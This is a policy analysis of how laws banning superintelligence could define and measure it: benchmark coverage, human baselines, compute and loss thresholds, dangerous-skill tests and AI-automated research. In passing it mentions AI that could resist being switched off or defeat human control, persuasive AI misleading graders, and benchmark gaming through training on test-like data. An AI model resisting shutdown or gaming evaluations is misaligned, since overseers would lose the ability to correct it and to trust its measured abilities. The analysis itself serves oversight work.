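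Evaluators can't test a system on every task, so they need a finite list of tests, which they can build from mental abilities or from jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its list on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores. The theory divides cognition into broad abilities, such as working memory and visual processing, and divides those into narrower ones. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, instead uses computer-based projects from the real economy, in fields such as architecture and game development.

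Each approach leaves out something a regulator needs. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude economically valuable specialist know-how, so an AI could get full marks without being able to do a surveyor's job. A list of jobs omits activities that matter a great deal to safety but that few people pay for openly, such as deception. A regulator would do best to combine the two approaches and explicitly list the dangerous skills to test.

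The result also depends on how the list divides the tasks. If an AI beats everyone at mathematics but loses to everyone at management, its coverage is 80 per cent on a list with 40 kinds of mathematical task and 10 kinds of management task, and 20 per cent if those numbers are swapped. No fact about the AI determines which list is right, so the regulator has to publish the list before anyone runs the test.

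### Choosing the people and the version of the AI

Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* proposes giving the same tasks to an AI and to a demographically representative sample of adults, then reporting where the AI falls in the human distribution for each ability. This shows how the AI compares with people in general, but is a poor guide to whether it outperforms humans at skilled work. An AI could translate Japanese better than 99 per cent of British adults and still be worse than every professional translator. Todd makes the same point about hiring in *Do we already have AGI?*, since employers look for specialists rather than random people. He notes that Google DeepMind's older five-level scheme compares AI with skilled humans, so that an AI is "competent" if it beats half of them and "expert" if it beats 90 per cent.

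Evaluators can estimate the 90th percentile of a profession from a moderate sample, but how skilled the best person in a sample is depends on how many people they recruit. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of 10 recruits will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. An evaluator could therefore make an AI look superhuman by recruiting only a few experts. The regulator should fix the number of experts and retest the top scorer, because the highest score in a single round usually partly reflects luck.

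The version of the AI matters as much as the choice of people. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games without instructions, whose rules and goal players have to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Wu Jiangfeng, a Chinese commentator, explains in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026) that the lower score is closer to the ability of the model alone, while the higher one measures a complete system that engineers have optimised.

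Researchers comparing models from different companies have good reason to prefer the standard harness, but a regulator has more reason to use the higher score, because a ban should cover whatever a developer can easily do with its model. The run that scored 99.9 per cent with the better harness cost $18,817, which was less than the $26,098 spent on the run that scored 62.7 per cent.

ARC Prize had earlier tested about 500 members of the public on the games. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat harder to beat than the typical participant. With the better harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This is strong evidence that Astra learns unfamiliar games more efficiently than ordinary people. ARC Prize did not select participants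 for skill at puzzles, however, so the result is of little use for comparing Astra with experts.

### Fixing the margin

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, offers an unusually precise version of the test. The scale takes its name from an astronomer's ranking of civilisations by energy use, and it runs from simple office automation at level 0 to superintelligence at level 5. Evaluators group the tasks into families. For each family they calculate a margin:

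m = (q_AI − q_H) / (s / √n)

Here q_AI and q_H are the average scores of the AI and of a group of experts, both between 0 and 1. The number of tasks in the family is n, and s is the standard deviation, from task to task, of the gap between the two scores. The AI wins the family if m reaches a cut-off, for which Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage is then the share of the N families that the AI wins:

Γ = (1/N) × Σ χ(F), where χ(F) = 1 if m ≥ 2 in family F, and 0 otherwise

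A superintelligence needs coverage of at least 0.95. It must also meet conditions on self-improvement, coordination, cost and innovation.

The formula has a serious weakness, because its denominator shrinks as evaluators add tasks. If s is 0.2 and a family contains 16 tasks, the denominator is 0.05 and the AI needs an average lead of 0.10. A lead of 0.02 is enough with 400 tasks, and 0.004 is enough with 10,000. The same AI could fail the test and later pass it only because evaluators had added tasks. The margin m therefore measures the statistical significance of the AI's lead rather than its size.

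A regulator could fix this by subtracting a minimum lead from the numerator. With a minimum of 0.10, the AI would need a measured lead of 0.20 to pass a test of 16 tasks, or 0.12 to pass one of 400. An AI whose true lead was 0.05 would almost certainly fail on any large set. Where experts score close to 1, the regulator could set the minimum as a share of the gap between their score and 1. Chojecki measures what AI agents gain from working together in the same way. A lead of 0.05 closes half the gap when experts score 0.90, but only about 7 per cent when they score 0.30.

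### Sampling tasks and computing coverage

Nobody can test an AI on every task, so evaluators have to test a sample and infer the rest. If an AI wins on a share p of all tasks, the chance that it wins n randomly chosen tasks in a row is pⁿ. For p = 0.99, this chance first falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. An AI that wins all 299 sampled tasks has therefore shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that it wins on at least 99 per cent of all tasks. Showing that it wins on at least 95 per cent takes 59 tasks. If the evaluators allow one loss, the numbers rise to 473 and 93.

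These samples are small enough to be practical, but the test fails many systems that should pass. An AI that wins on 99.5 per cent of all tasks would win every task in a sample of 299 about 22 per cent of the time. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a system is not superintelligent.

The burden of proof therefore matters. If the ban applies only once officials have proved that a system is superintelligent, most borderline systems will escape it. Legislators could instead require the developer to prove that its system falls short. Ten losses in 100 sampled tasks would be enough, because a system that wins on 95 per cent of tasks would have less than a 3 per cent chance of losing ten or more. A developer with a clearly limited product could meet this requirement in an afternoon, while one close to the threshold would struggle, as a cautious legislature would want.

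Chojecki's coverage figure also tends to be too low. Suppose an AI leads the experts by 0.10 in all of 100 families, with s again at 0.2 and 36 tasks in each family. Its margin averages 3 but would fall below 2 by chance in about 16 families, so the evaluators would report coverage of about 84 per cent even though the AI is ahead in every family. They would need about 54 tasks per family to expect 95 per cent. Chojecki also requires the AI to reach the cut-off in every family, which makes the 95 per cent figure redundant. With 36 tasks per family, this AI would do that about once in 30 million attempts.

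The cost of measuring human performance depends on how long the tasks take. A hundred families of 54 tasks make 5,400 tasks. If each takes one expert one day, at $1,000 a day, the comparison costs $5.4 million. If each takes 20 working days, it costs $108 million. Using several experts per task multiplies these costs. Evaluators will therefore be tempted to use short tasks, which AI does best.

All these calculations assume that the evaluators draw tasks independently and that the AI has not seen them before. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material very similar to the test, and they recommend rephrasing questions or using similar but distinct ones. Google's protocol also relies on tasks that the evaluators keep secret. A regulator could publish the types of task, so that developers know the rule, but withhold the tasks themselves.

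### Scoring work that no human can check

Examiners testing for superintelligence have to recognise answers better than any they could produce themselves. In mathematics, they can use a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. They can then rely on the result even if they can't follow a long proof. They still have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what they think it means, but this is usually much quicker than checking the proof themselves.

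Contests can be scored without understanding how the winner won. People can see that a chess engine wins without understanding its moves, and the same is true of a system attacking a computer network that another team defends. The Elo system used in chess converts results into ratings. A lead of D points corresponds to an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a draw as half a win. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra gained around 80 points on long professional tasks, so it would come out ahead of its predecessor in about 61 of 100 comparisons. Showing whether either model outperforms people would require human contestants in the same pool.

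Examiners can score forecasts once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they actually believe. If an event happens after the experts gave it 70 per cent and the AI 80 per cent, the experts score 0.09 and the AI 0.04. One event is too few to show which is better. If the AI's true advantage is 0.02 and the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, the examiners need about 400 resolved questions to reach Chojecki's cut-off. Questions about next month are easy to collect, but a forecast for 2036 can't be scored in time to judge a system that a company wants to build in 2027.

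Examiners can measure the real consequences of some work. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. That suggests poor judgment, but many shops with human managers also lose money at first, so a proper test would compare the shop with similar ones run by experienced managers.

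Much valuable work cannot be scored by any of these methods. No checker or contest can establish whether one constitution or merger plan is better than another, and the consequences may take decades to appear. Examiners can ask experts to judge, but experts may fail to recognise an answer that is beyond them. They may also prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one, and some AI systems are very persuasive. If a fifth of the task types on a regulator's list have no reliable scoring method, nobody can prove coverage above 80 per cent, however capable the AI is. The regulator must then drop those tasks or accept that no system can be shown to meet the 95 per cent threshold.

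### The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues

*A Definition of AGI* is the best-known attempt to carry out most of these steps. It compares AI systems with a single type of person, the well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities at up to 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
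| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues have not posted newer scores on the project's website, so there are none for the models of late 2026. Graders mark the tasks by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals.

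The total of 57 doesn't show how few abilities GPT-5 has fully matched. It earned full marks in only two of the ten, so its coverage, even against an educated adult, was 20 per cent. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. An AI with 90 per cent on speed and nothing on memory storage still gets nine points for speed, though it's doubtful whether a system that cannot retain new information is generally intelligent at all.

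Chojecki avoids this by using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, so a zero on any ability makes the mean zero. But this overcorrects. GPT-5's ten scores have a geometric mean of zero, but it would jump to 49 per cent if the memory score rose by one point. For a definition that requires superiority at essentially all tasks, counting the abilities on which an AI outperforms humans is better than either kind of average.

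Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that developers hide weaknesses with workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a model without lasting memory can reread a huge amount of text each time it answers. A psychologist may want to ignore such workarounds, but a regulator who cares about results should count them whenever they work. According to the paper, these workarounds tend to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

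The AGI score can't identify a superintelligence, because it stops at the level of a proficient adult. An AI slightly better than such a person at everything would score 100, and so would one a thousand times better. A low score does rule out superintelligence, since an AI that trails educated adults at several abilities cannot be outperforming all humans at essentially everything.

### The evidence from late 2026

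The clearest superhuman results come from mathematics and computer science. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026, including an AI proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. They also list a proof, formalised in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum computers. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a computer-checked proof in October. Whole research fields had failed to settle these questions, so the results meet even the group standard in parts of mathematics.

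They don't establish how large those parts are, because the problems weren't a random sample and a list of successes leaves out the problems that AI tried and failed to solve. To measure this, an evaluator would need to choose a sample of open problems in advance and publish every outcome.

Most of the detailed evidence about other abilities concerns GPT-6 Astra. Developers have released newer models since, so its scores are a minimum for what AI can do at the end of the year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user seize control of a computer, and drafted repairs for them. Another AI translated a program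 of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks.

The scores are much lower on work that resembles ordinary employment. Wu reports 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which imitates office processes. In Wu's view, Astra approaches or exceeds human ability when the rules are clear and someone can verify the answer, but still fails often when the process is long and the goal is vague. These percentages do not show how Astra compares with people. An experienced clerk might also fail some of the AutomationBench tasks, but probably not most of them, because offices could hardly function if clerks did.

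Reliability falls quickly as tasks get longer. According to Huxiu, Astra can work alone for 12 hours on a task if the user accepts success half the time, but for only 70 minutes if the user requires 80 per cent. If its success rate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, a common model for such data, it would reach 95 per cent reliability only on tasks of about five minutes. That extrapolation is rough because it uses only two points, but the measured figures are already far below what an employer expects of a competent professional on a day's work.

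Astra also still hallucinates. The Next Web reports that its hallucination rate on a knowledge benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis fell from 92 to 51 per cent. This is a large improvement, but an expert witness or pharmacist with that record would lose their job. Astra scored 61 on the firm's general index, no better than the model it replaced and five points behind Fable 5.1.

Persuasion is harder to judge. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that tests AI systems, cites a May 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues in which language models were more persuasive than people with an incentive to persuade. The models have improved a great deal since then. But an incentive doesn't give someone the skill of a trial lawyer or a professional negotiator, so the result is better evidence that models outperform motivated people than that they outperform the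 best persuaders. Winning someone's agreement in one exchange is also a different task from keeping a coalition together for a year.

A system's long-range forecasts take years to score, and by the time enough questions have resolved, the system will be obsolete. So nobody can yet show whether the models of late 2026 beat the best human forecasters on questions about strategy and geopolitics several years ahead.

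### Which definitions today's systems meet

| Definition of superintelligence | Do the strongest systems meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, performance test | Probably | They match ordinary people across a broad range of tasks |
| S. 2938 | Cannot be settled | No test shows whether self-modification could defeat human control |
| 2025 statement | No | They fail too often at long, loosely defined work |
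| OpenAI, if it requires breadth | No | People with AI help can still correct many of its errors |
| Chojecki | No | Coverage is well below 95 per cent |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | They outperform large groups of experts only in some fields |
| ControlAI | Cannot be settled | The answer depends on secret British defences |
| Scher and colleagues | Almost certainly not | They are unreliable over long plans, though no test can exclude it |

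The "no" for the 2025 statement is fairly secure, because an AI fails if it loses on even a small share of task types. On a list of ten equally important abilities, a single loss means the AI outperforms humans on at most 90 per cent. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* observes that what Astra learns during a session "dies with the run" and that AI models don't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months. People routinely retain what they learn and adapt to colleagues. Any reasonable list would include several kinds of task that depend on these abilities, such as supervising a trainee or managing a long project.

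The "probably" for Sanders and Casar has more immediate consequences, because their definition, as summarized, could outlaw a commercial product that every stricter performance definition excludes. If "human" in the summary means an ordinary adult, there is a strong case that Astra qualifies, since it learns new games in fewer moves than most people, solves mathematics that almost nobody can and writes working software. But a court might decide that "a broad range" means nearly everything, in which case Astra would not qualify.

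Similar differences explain the dispute about AGI. Forrester, a consultancy, wrote down its criteria in August 2025 and concludes that Astra barely meets the lowest of its four stages, in which a system works effectively within one domain under close supervision. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra qualifies, because the games in its test have fixed rules and closed goals. People who agree on every test result can still disagree about AGI if they put the threshold in different places. Their disagreement is therefore not proof that no system has crossed the threshold, although Huxiu argues that it is, on the grounds that a real crossing would end the dispute.

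### How uneven ability delays the verdict

AI improves faster at some tasks than others, so a rule that requires superiority at essentially all of them does not take effect until the slowest abilities catch up. Suppose AI overtakes the best experts on half of all task types by 2028, and the dates when it overtakes them on each type follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. It would then reach a threshold of 95 per cent nearly five years later. During those years, it would be superhuman at most tasks but would not legally count as a superintelligence.

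The delay matters more because dangerous abilities seem to be arriving before many ordinary ones. In results from 2026, AI systems were far better at hacking and mathematics than at running a shop or doing office administration. Developers can more easily train systems on tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring, such as breaking into a computer. AI research, which could speed up everything else, also includes many tasks with measurable results.

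Coverage may not rise gradually either, because many of the remaining failures share a cause. For example, 30 of 100 task types might require an AI to remember what happened weeks earlier. An AI without lasting memory that wins on 68 of the other 70 would have 68 per cent coverage. If its developer then found a good way to store memories, coverage could rise to 98 per cent in a single release. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have already jumped in this way. Forrester notes that leading models scored about 1 per cent on it until, roughly six months after the benchmark's launch, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

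Wu cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who expects the opposite, that AGI will merge smoothly into existing growth with no visible turning point. Both could be right, since the economy takes time to absorb a new ability, even one that appears overnight. For a ban on development, however, the sudden change in ability is what matters. A regulator who saw coverage stay near 70 per cent for two years could reasonably think superintelligence was a long way off, and the next test result would arrive only after the developer had built it.

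## Drawing a line that is crossed before superintelligence

Once an AI system meets the definition of superintelligence, it is too late for a ban on development to prevent it. Its developer can copy it, thieves can steal it, and it may be able to resist being switched off. Scher and colleagues add that governments would then have to control everyone who runs such a system as well as everyone who trains one, which would take much more invasive measures. A ban therefore needs a precursor threshold, a measurable line that a developer reaches before building a superintelligence. Legislators, campaigners and companies have proposed lines based on the computing power used in training, on dangerous skills, and on how much AI research the AI does itself.

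### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at standard precision, so 10,000 of them working at half that speed would take nearly eight months to perform 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. They chose compute because it is easier to define and measure.

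S. 2938, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require testing above a compute threshold. The draft treaty would ban training above one, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, also proposes such a ban.

| Proposal | Operations | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Draft treaty | 10²³ | Ban on further training of models that predate the treaty |
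| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Ban on training new models |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | Developer must report its compute |
| S. 2938 | 10²⁶ | Developer must take part in government testing |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Ban |

The two bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. Anyone can download many of these models, so the treaty wouldn't restrict their use, only further training that greatly improves them. Aguirre's cap exceeded the compute of any system that existed when he proposed it. That gap closes quickly, because the compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety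 Report 2026*, which amounts to tenfold growth in about 17 months.

Under S. 2938, a developer that refuses to take part in the testing may not release its system and pays a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not stop a developer from training a superintelligence, testing it as required and keeping it in the laboratory.

A training limit doesn't restrict how many copies of a model run at once or how long they work on a problem. Aguirre would therefore also cap an AI system's speed at 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s.

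Developers can also avoid a training limit by using one model to teach another, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Aguirre's accounting scheme, on the *Keep the Future Human* website, counts every computation that could have changed a model's output, including the work of any AI that produced its training data, unless a person has significantly changed that data. This closes the loophole in principle, but a company that collects text from the internet often can't know which AI wrote it.

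### How fast a compute limit erodes

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor a each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take this many after t years:

C(t) = C₀ / aᵗ

If training efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, in three years. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would then permit systems that need 2.7 × 10²⁷ today.

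Estimates of the true rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two to six times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about three times a year from the cost of running openly available models at a given level of performance, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares earlier models with later ones that match them using less training compute. It finds reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but calls the method quite unreliable. The highest central estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute that also produced the draft treaty. A calculation in the comments on the LessWrong version of that post gives 16 to 26 times a year when some unusually inefficient models are left out.

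Epoch AI's best guess is ten times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. This is an informal judgment, and its author does not hold it firmly. It is still the most suitable figure for a regulator, because it includes gains from better data and the later stages of training, which most other estimates leave out. The table applies it to a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The last column uses 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. The treaty's drafters calculate that such a cluster can perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year.

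| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After three years | Years until 16 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 |
| 10× | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 2.3 |
| 50× | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 |

Many organisations could afford to train a dangerous system long before it fits on 16 chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that a customer can rent enough cloud computing for a training run of about 10²⁴ operations, often at short notice, for at most tens of millions of dollars. If the computing needed to train a given system falls tenfold each year, one that needs 10²⁶ operations today will come within that budget in two years. A fixed limit would need revision at least once a year, and under S. 2938 each new definition would require a joint resolution of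 Congress.

Scher and colleagues would slow the erosion by banning the research that causes it. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Their strongest reason for a ban is that progress comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is equivalent to two years of average progress. Another such advance could make a limit obsolete before anyone noticed. But a research ban is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can develop an idea on paper.

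A compute limit may slow the search for better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a team at the University of Chicago, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Together, all the innovations it tested made training only about eight times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations, whereas an earlier study had put the decade's gains for large models at 22,000 times. If developers could no longer train large models, they would lose part of those gains. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations and did not measure gains from better data, so a regulator should not count on algorithmic progress slowing much.

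The limit also has to leave time to react. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, developers' effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, or about sevenfold (the square root of 50) in six months. A government that takes six months to detect and stop a violation therefore needs a limit no higher than about one-seventh of the dangerous level. Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, which is the best argument for setting the limit low.

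### Limiting how well a model predicts

A language model is first trained to predict text one fragment at a time, in a stage called pretraining. Its pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. For example, the loss on a fragment is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.22 if the probability was 0.8. Better algorithms reduce the loss even if compute stays the same, so they weaken a limit on compute but would not weaken a limit on loss.

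Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a limit in November 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which companies would agree on shared ceilings for loss and some other measurements. No company would go past a ceiling until it could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a set milestone. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubted that loss was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress seems to come from efficiency.

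Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards, and that stage can make a large difference to capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. A limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies would also need to measure loss on the same text, which none of them could be allowed to train on. OpenAI measured its published figures on its own code.

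Those figures also show how suddenly the pace can change. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A regulator in 2025 would have expected the next fall of 0.1 to take four and a half years, but at the new rate it takes less than eight months. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the pace should drop again. But even a one-off jump would have carried OpenAI past any line set just above its 2025 models.

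### Dangerous skills

Tests of dangerous skills measure what a regulator actually fears. ControlAI's draft British law would make ministers list four "precursor skills", which an AI has only if it can use them without meaningful human direction:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring enough money to pay for infrastructure, services or staff
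- developing high-risk technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots.

The draft requires developers to take prescribed precautions against a "material improvement" in any of the listed skills, meaning an increase that an expert in AI evaluation would consider meaningful. It sets no maximum level for any skill. The precautions include filtering training data and not rewarding the listed skills during training. Anyone who deliberately works to produce a material improvement commits the same offence as someone who tries to build a superintelligence. If the improvement was an accident, the court presumes there was a substantial risk of developing a superintelligence, but the prosecution must still show that the developer was reckless.

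This would criminalise a lot of useful work. Security companies train AI to break into computer systems so they can fix weaknesses before criminals find them, and beneficial intentions are no defence under the draft. An AI that ran a chain of shops at a profit would be acquiring money independently. Developers must also manage other abilities that could carry over into the listed ones. Since reasoning and planning help with all four, that duty could apply to almost any improvement in a general model.

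The test could also miss dangerous progress. Because it measures improvement without a fixed starting point, a developer could release ten versions in a row, each 5 per cent better at hacking than the last. An expert might consider every step trivial, yet the last version would be 63 per cent better than the original. Evaluators also need tests hard enough to show an improvement. GPT-6 Astra already scores 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so its successors cannot score higher on it, however much their hacking improves. Regulators could solve the first problem by measuring each skill against a named model from a fixed date, and reduce the second by using contests in which the opponents also improve.

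Even a good test of skill can only be applied later than a compute limit, because evaluators need at least a partly trained model. ControlAI's draft allows for this delay by letting a minister issue emergency directions. If a skill approaches a level that threatens national security, the minister can halt the work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer has broken no rule.

### AI that does AI research

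Automated AI research is a warning sign because it could shorten the time left to respond to every other warning. ControlAI's draft calls it a "precursor accelerant" and makes it an offence to intentionally pursue the goal of enabling AI to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". An AI has material autonomy if it shapes the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

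A developer could avoid the offence by having an employee approve every stage without understanding it. The draft's rules on dangerous skills disregard "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but the draft has no such wording for research. Adding it would be a small change with a large effect, because people will be more tempted to approve AI's plans unread as AI does more of the research.

Companies have drawn lines of their own. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treated an AI as critical if it could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, Anthropic set a lower line at AI that could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one at AI that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In its *Frontier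 Safety Framework* of September 2025, Google DeepMind set a line at AI that could replace any Google team working on improving AI, at a similar cost. METR watches for AI that speeds researchers up more than tenfold.

OpenAI's measure of speed is the closest to what a regulator needs to know, but it would be triggered late. At five times the 2024 pace, a company that waited three months to confirm the acceleration would make 15 months' worth of progress while it waited. Anthropic's entry-level line would probably give an earlier warning. A company can rewrite its own framework, so a law should state the line itself instead of referring to the company's document.

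Figures published in 2026 show AI's share of the work growing quickly. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Anthropic's researchers sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Outsiders can't check the ratings, because they came from Anthropic's own models and the researchers published only the totals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per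 cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

A share of the work is not the same as a gain in speed. If AI does a fraction a of the work s times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old pace, research as a whole speeds up by this factor:

1 / ((1 − a) + a / s)

If *a* is 0.26, research would be only 1.35 times as fast even if AI did its part instantly. AI would have to do at least 90 per cent of the work to reach METR's factor of ten. The true gain at Anthropic is probably larger than 1.35, because AI also helps with the work that people lead. METR (2026) cites researchers' own estimates of about two times in one survey and four times at Anthropic, but warns readers to treat both with great caution. A post listed in METR's *Notes* argues that Anthropic's programmers, who merge eight times as much code a day as before AI, are plausibly more than twice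 as productive. These estimated gains are all well below tenfold.

Regulators would struggle to obtain better measurements. METR explains that experiments comparing researchers with and without AI are very difficult to run accurately. Most tests of AI research ability have no human results for comparison, or only results from people who worked for 8 or 40 hours. In the title of their latest assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure" while they improve rapidly.

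The share of automated tasks may be the wrong thing to track, based on Tadepalli's model of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research with no additional chips or staff. For the loop to accelerate, AI must take over new research tasks quickly enough. It must also do the tasks it already has with less and less computing power, because the fixed supply of chips otherwise limits how many AI researchers a company can run. In each case, the ratio of the rate of improvement to the growth in research effort that produced it must be above 1.

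For new tasks, Tadepalli's central estimate of the ratio is 3.45, which is more than enough. For computing power it is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, which is barely enough. The loop accelerated in 49 per cent of simulations, but the data are so uncertain that Tadepalli does not regard this figure as a probability. The loop never accelerated when the rate of efficiency improvement was in the slowest fifth of the values tried, and it accelerated 85 per cent of the time when the rate was in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which might slow the loop. It still gives regulators a good reason to make companies report how much computing power their AI needs for a fixed set of research tasks, as well as how many tasks it can do.

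### False alarms and missed alarms

The obvious objection to all these lines is that they would stop useful AI. The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would prevent anyone from training even a harmless successor to models that millions of people already use. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing AI, and that the treaty's technical body could exempt safe projects, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the limit. They accept that the world would still lose some benefits. The exemptions would mainly help specialised systems, but much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from general models, which the treaty is meant to hold back.

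They consider the loss acceptable because governments can raise a limit that turns out to be too strict, but may not be able to undo the creation of a superintelligence. That is a strong argument for caution, though an overly strict limit can also do permanent harm. If it delays an effective cancer drug by five years, relaxing it later won't help the patients who died in that time.

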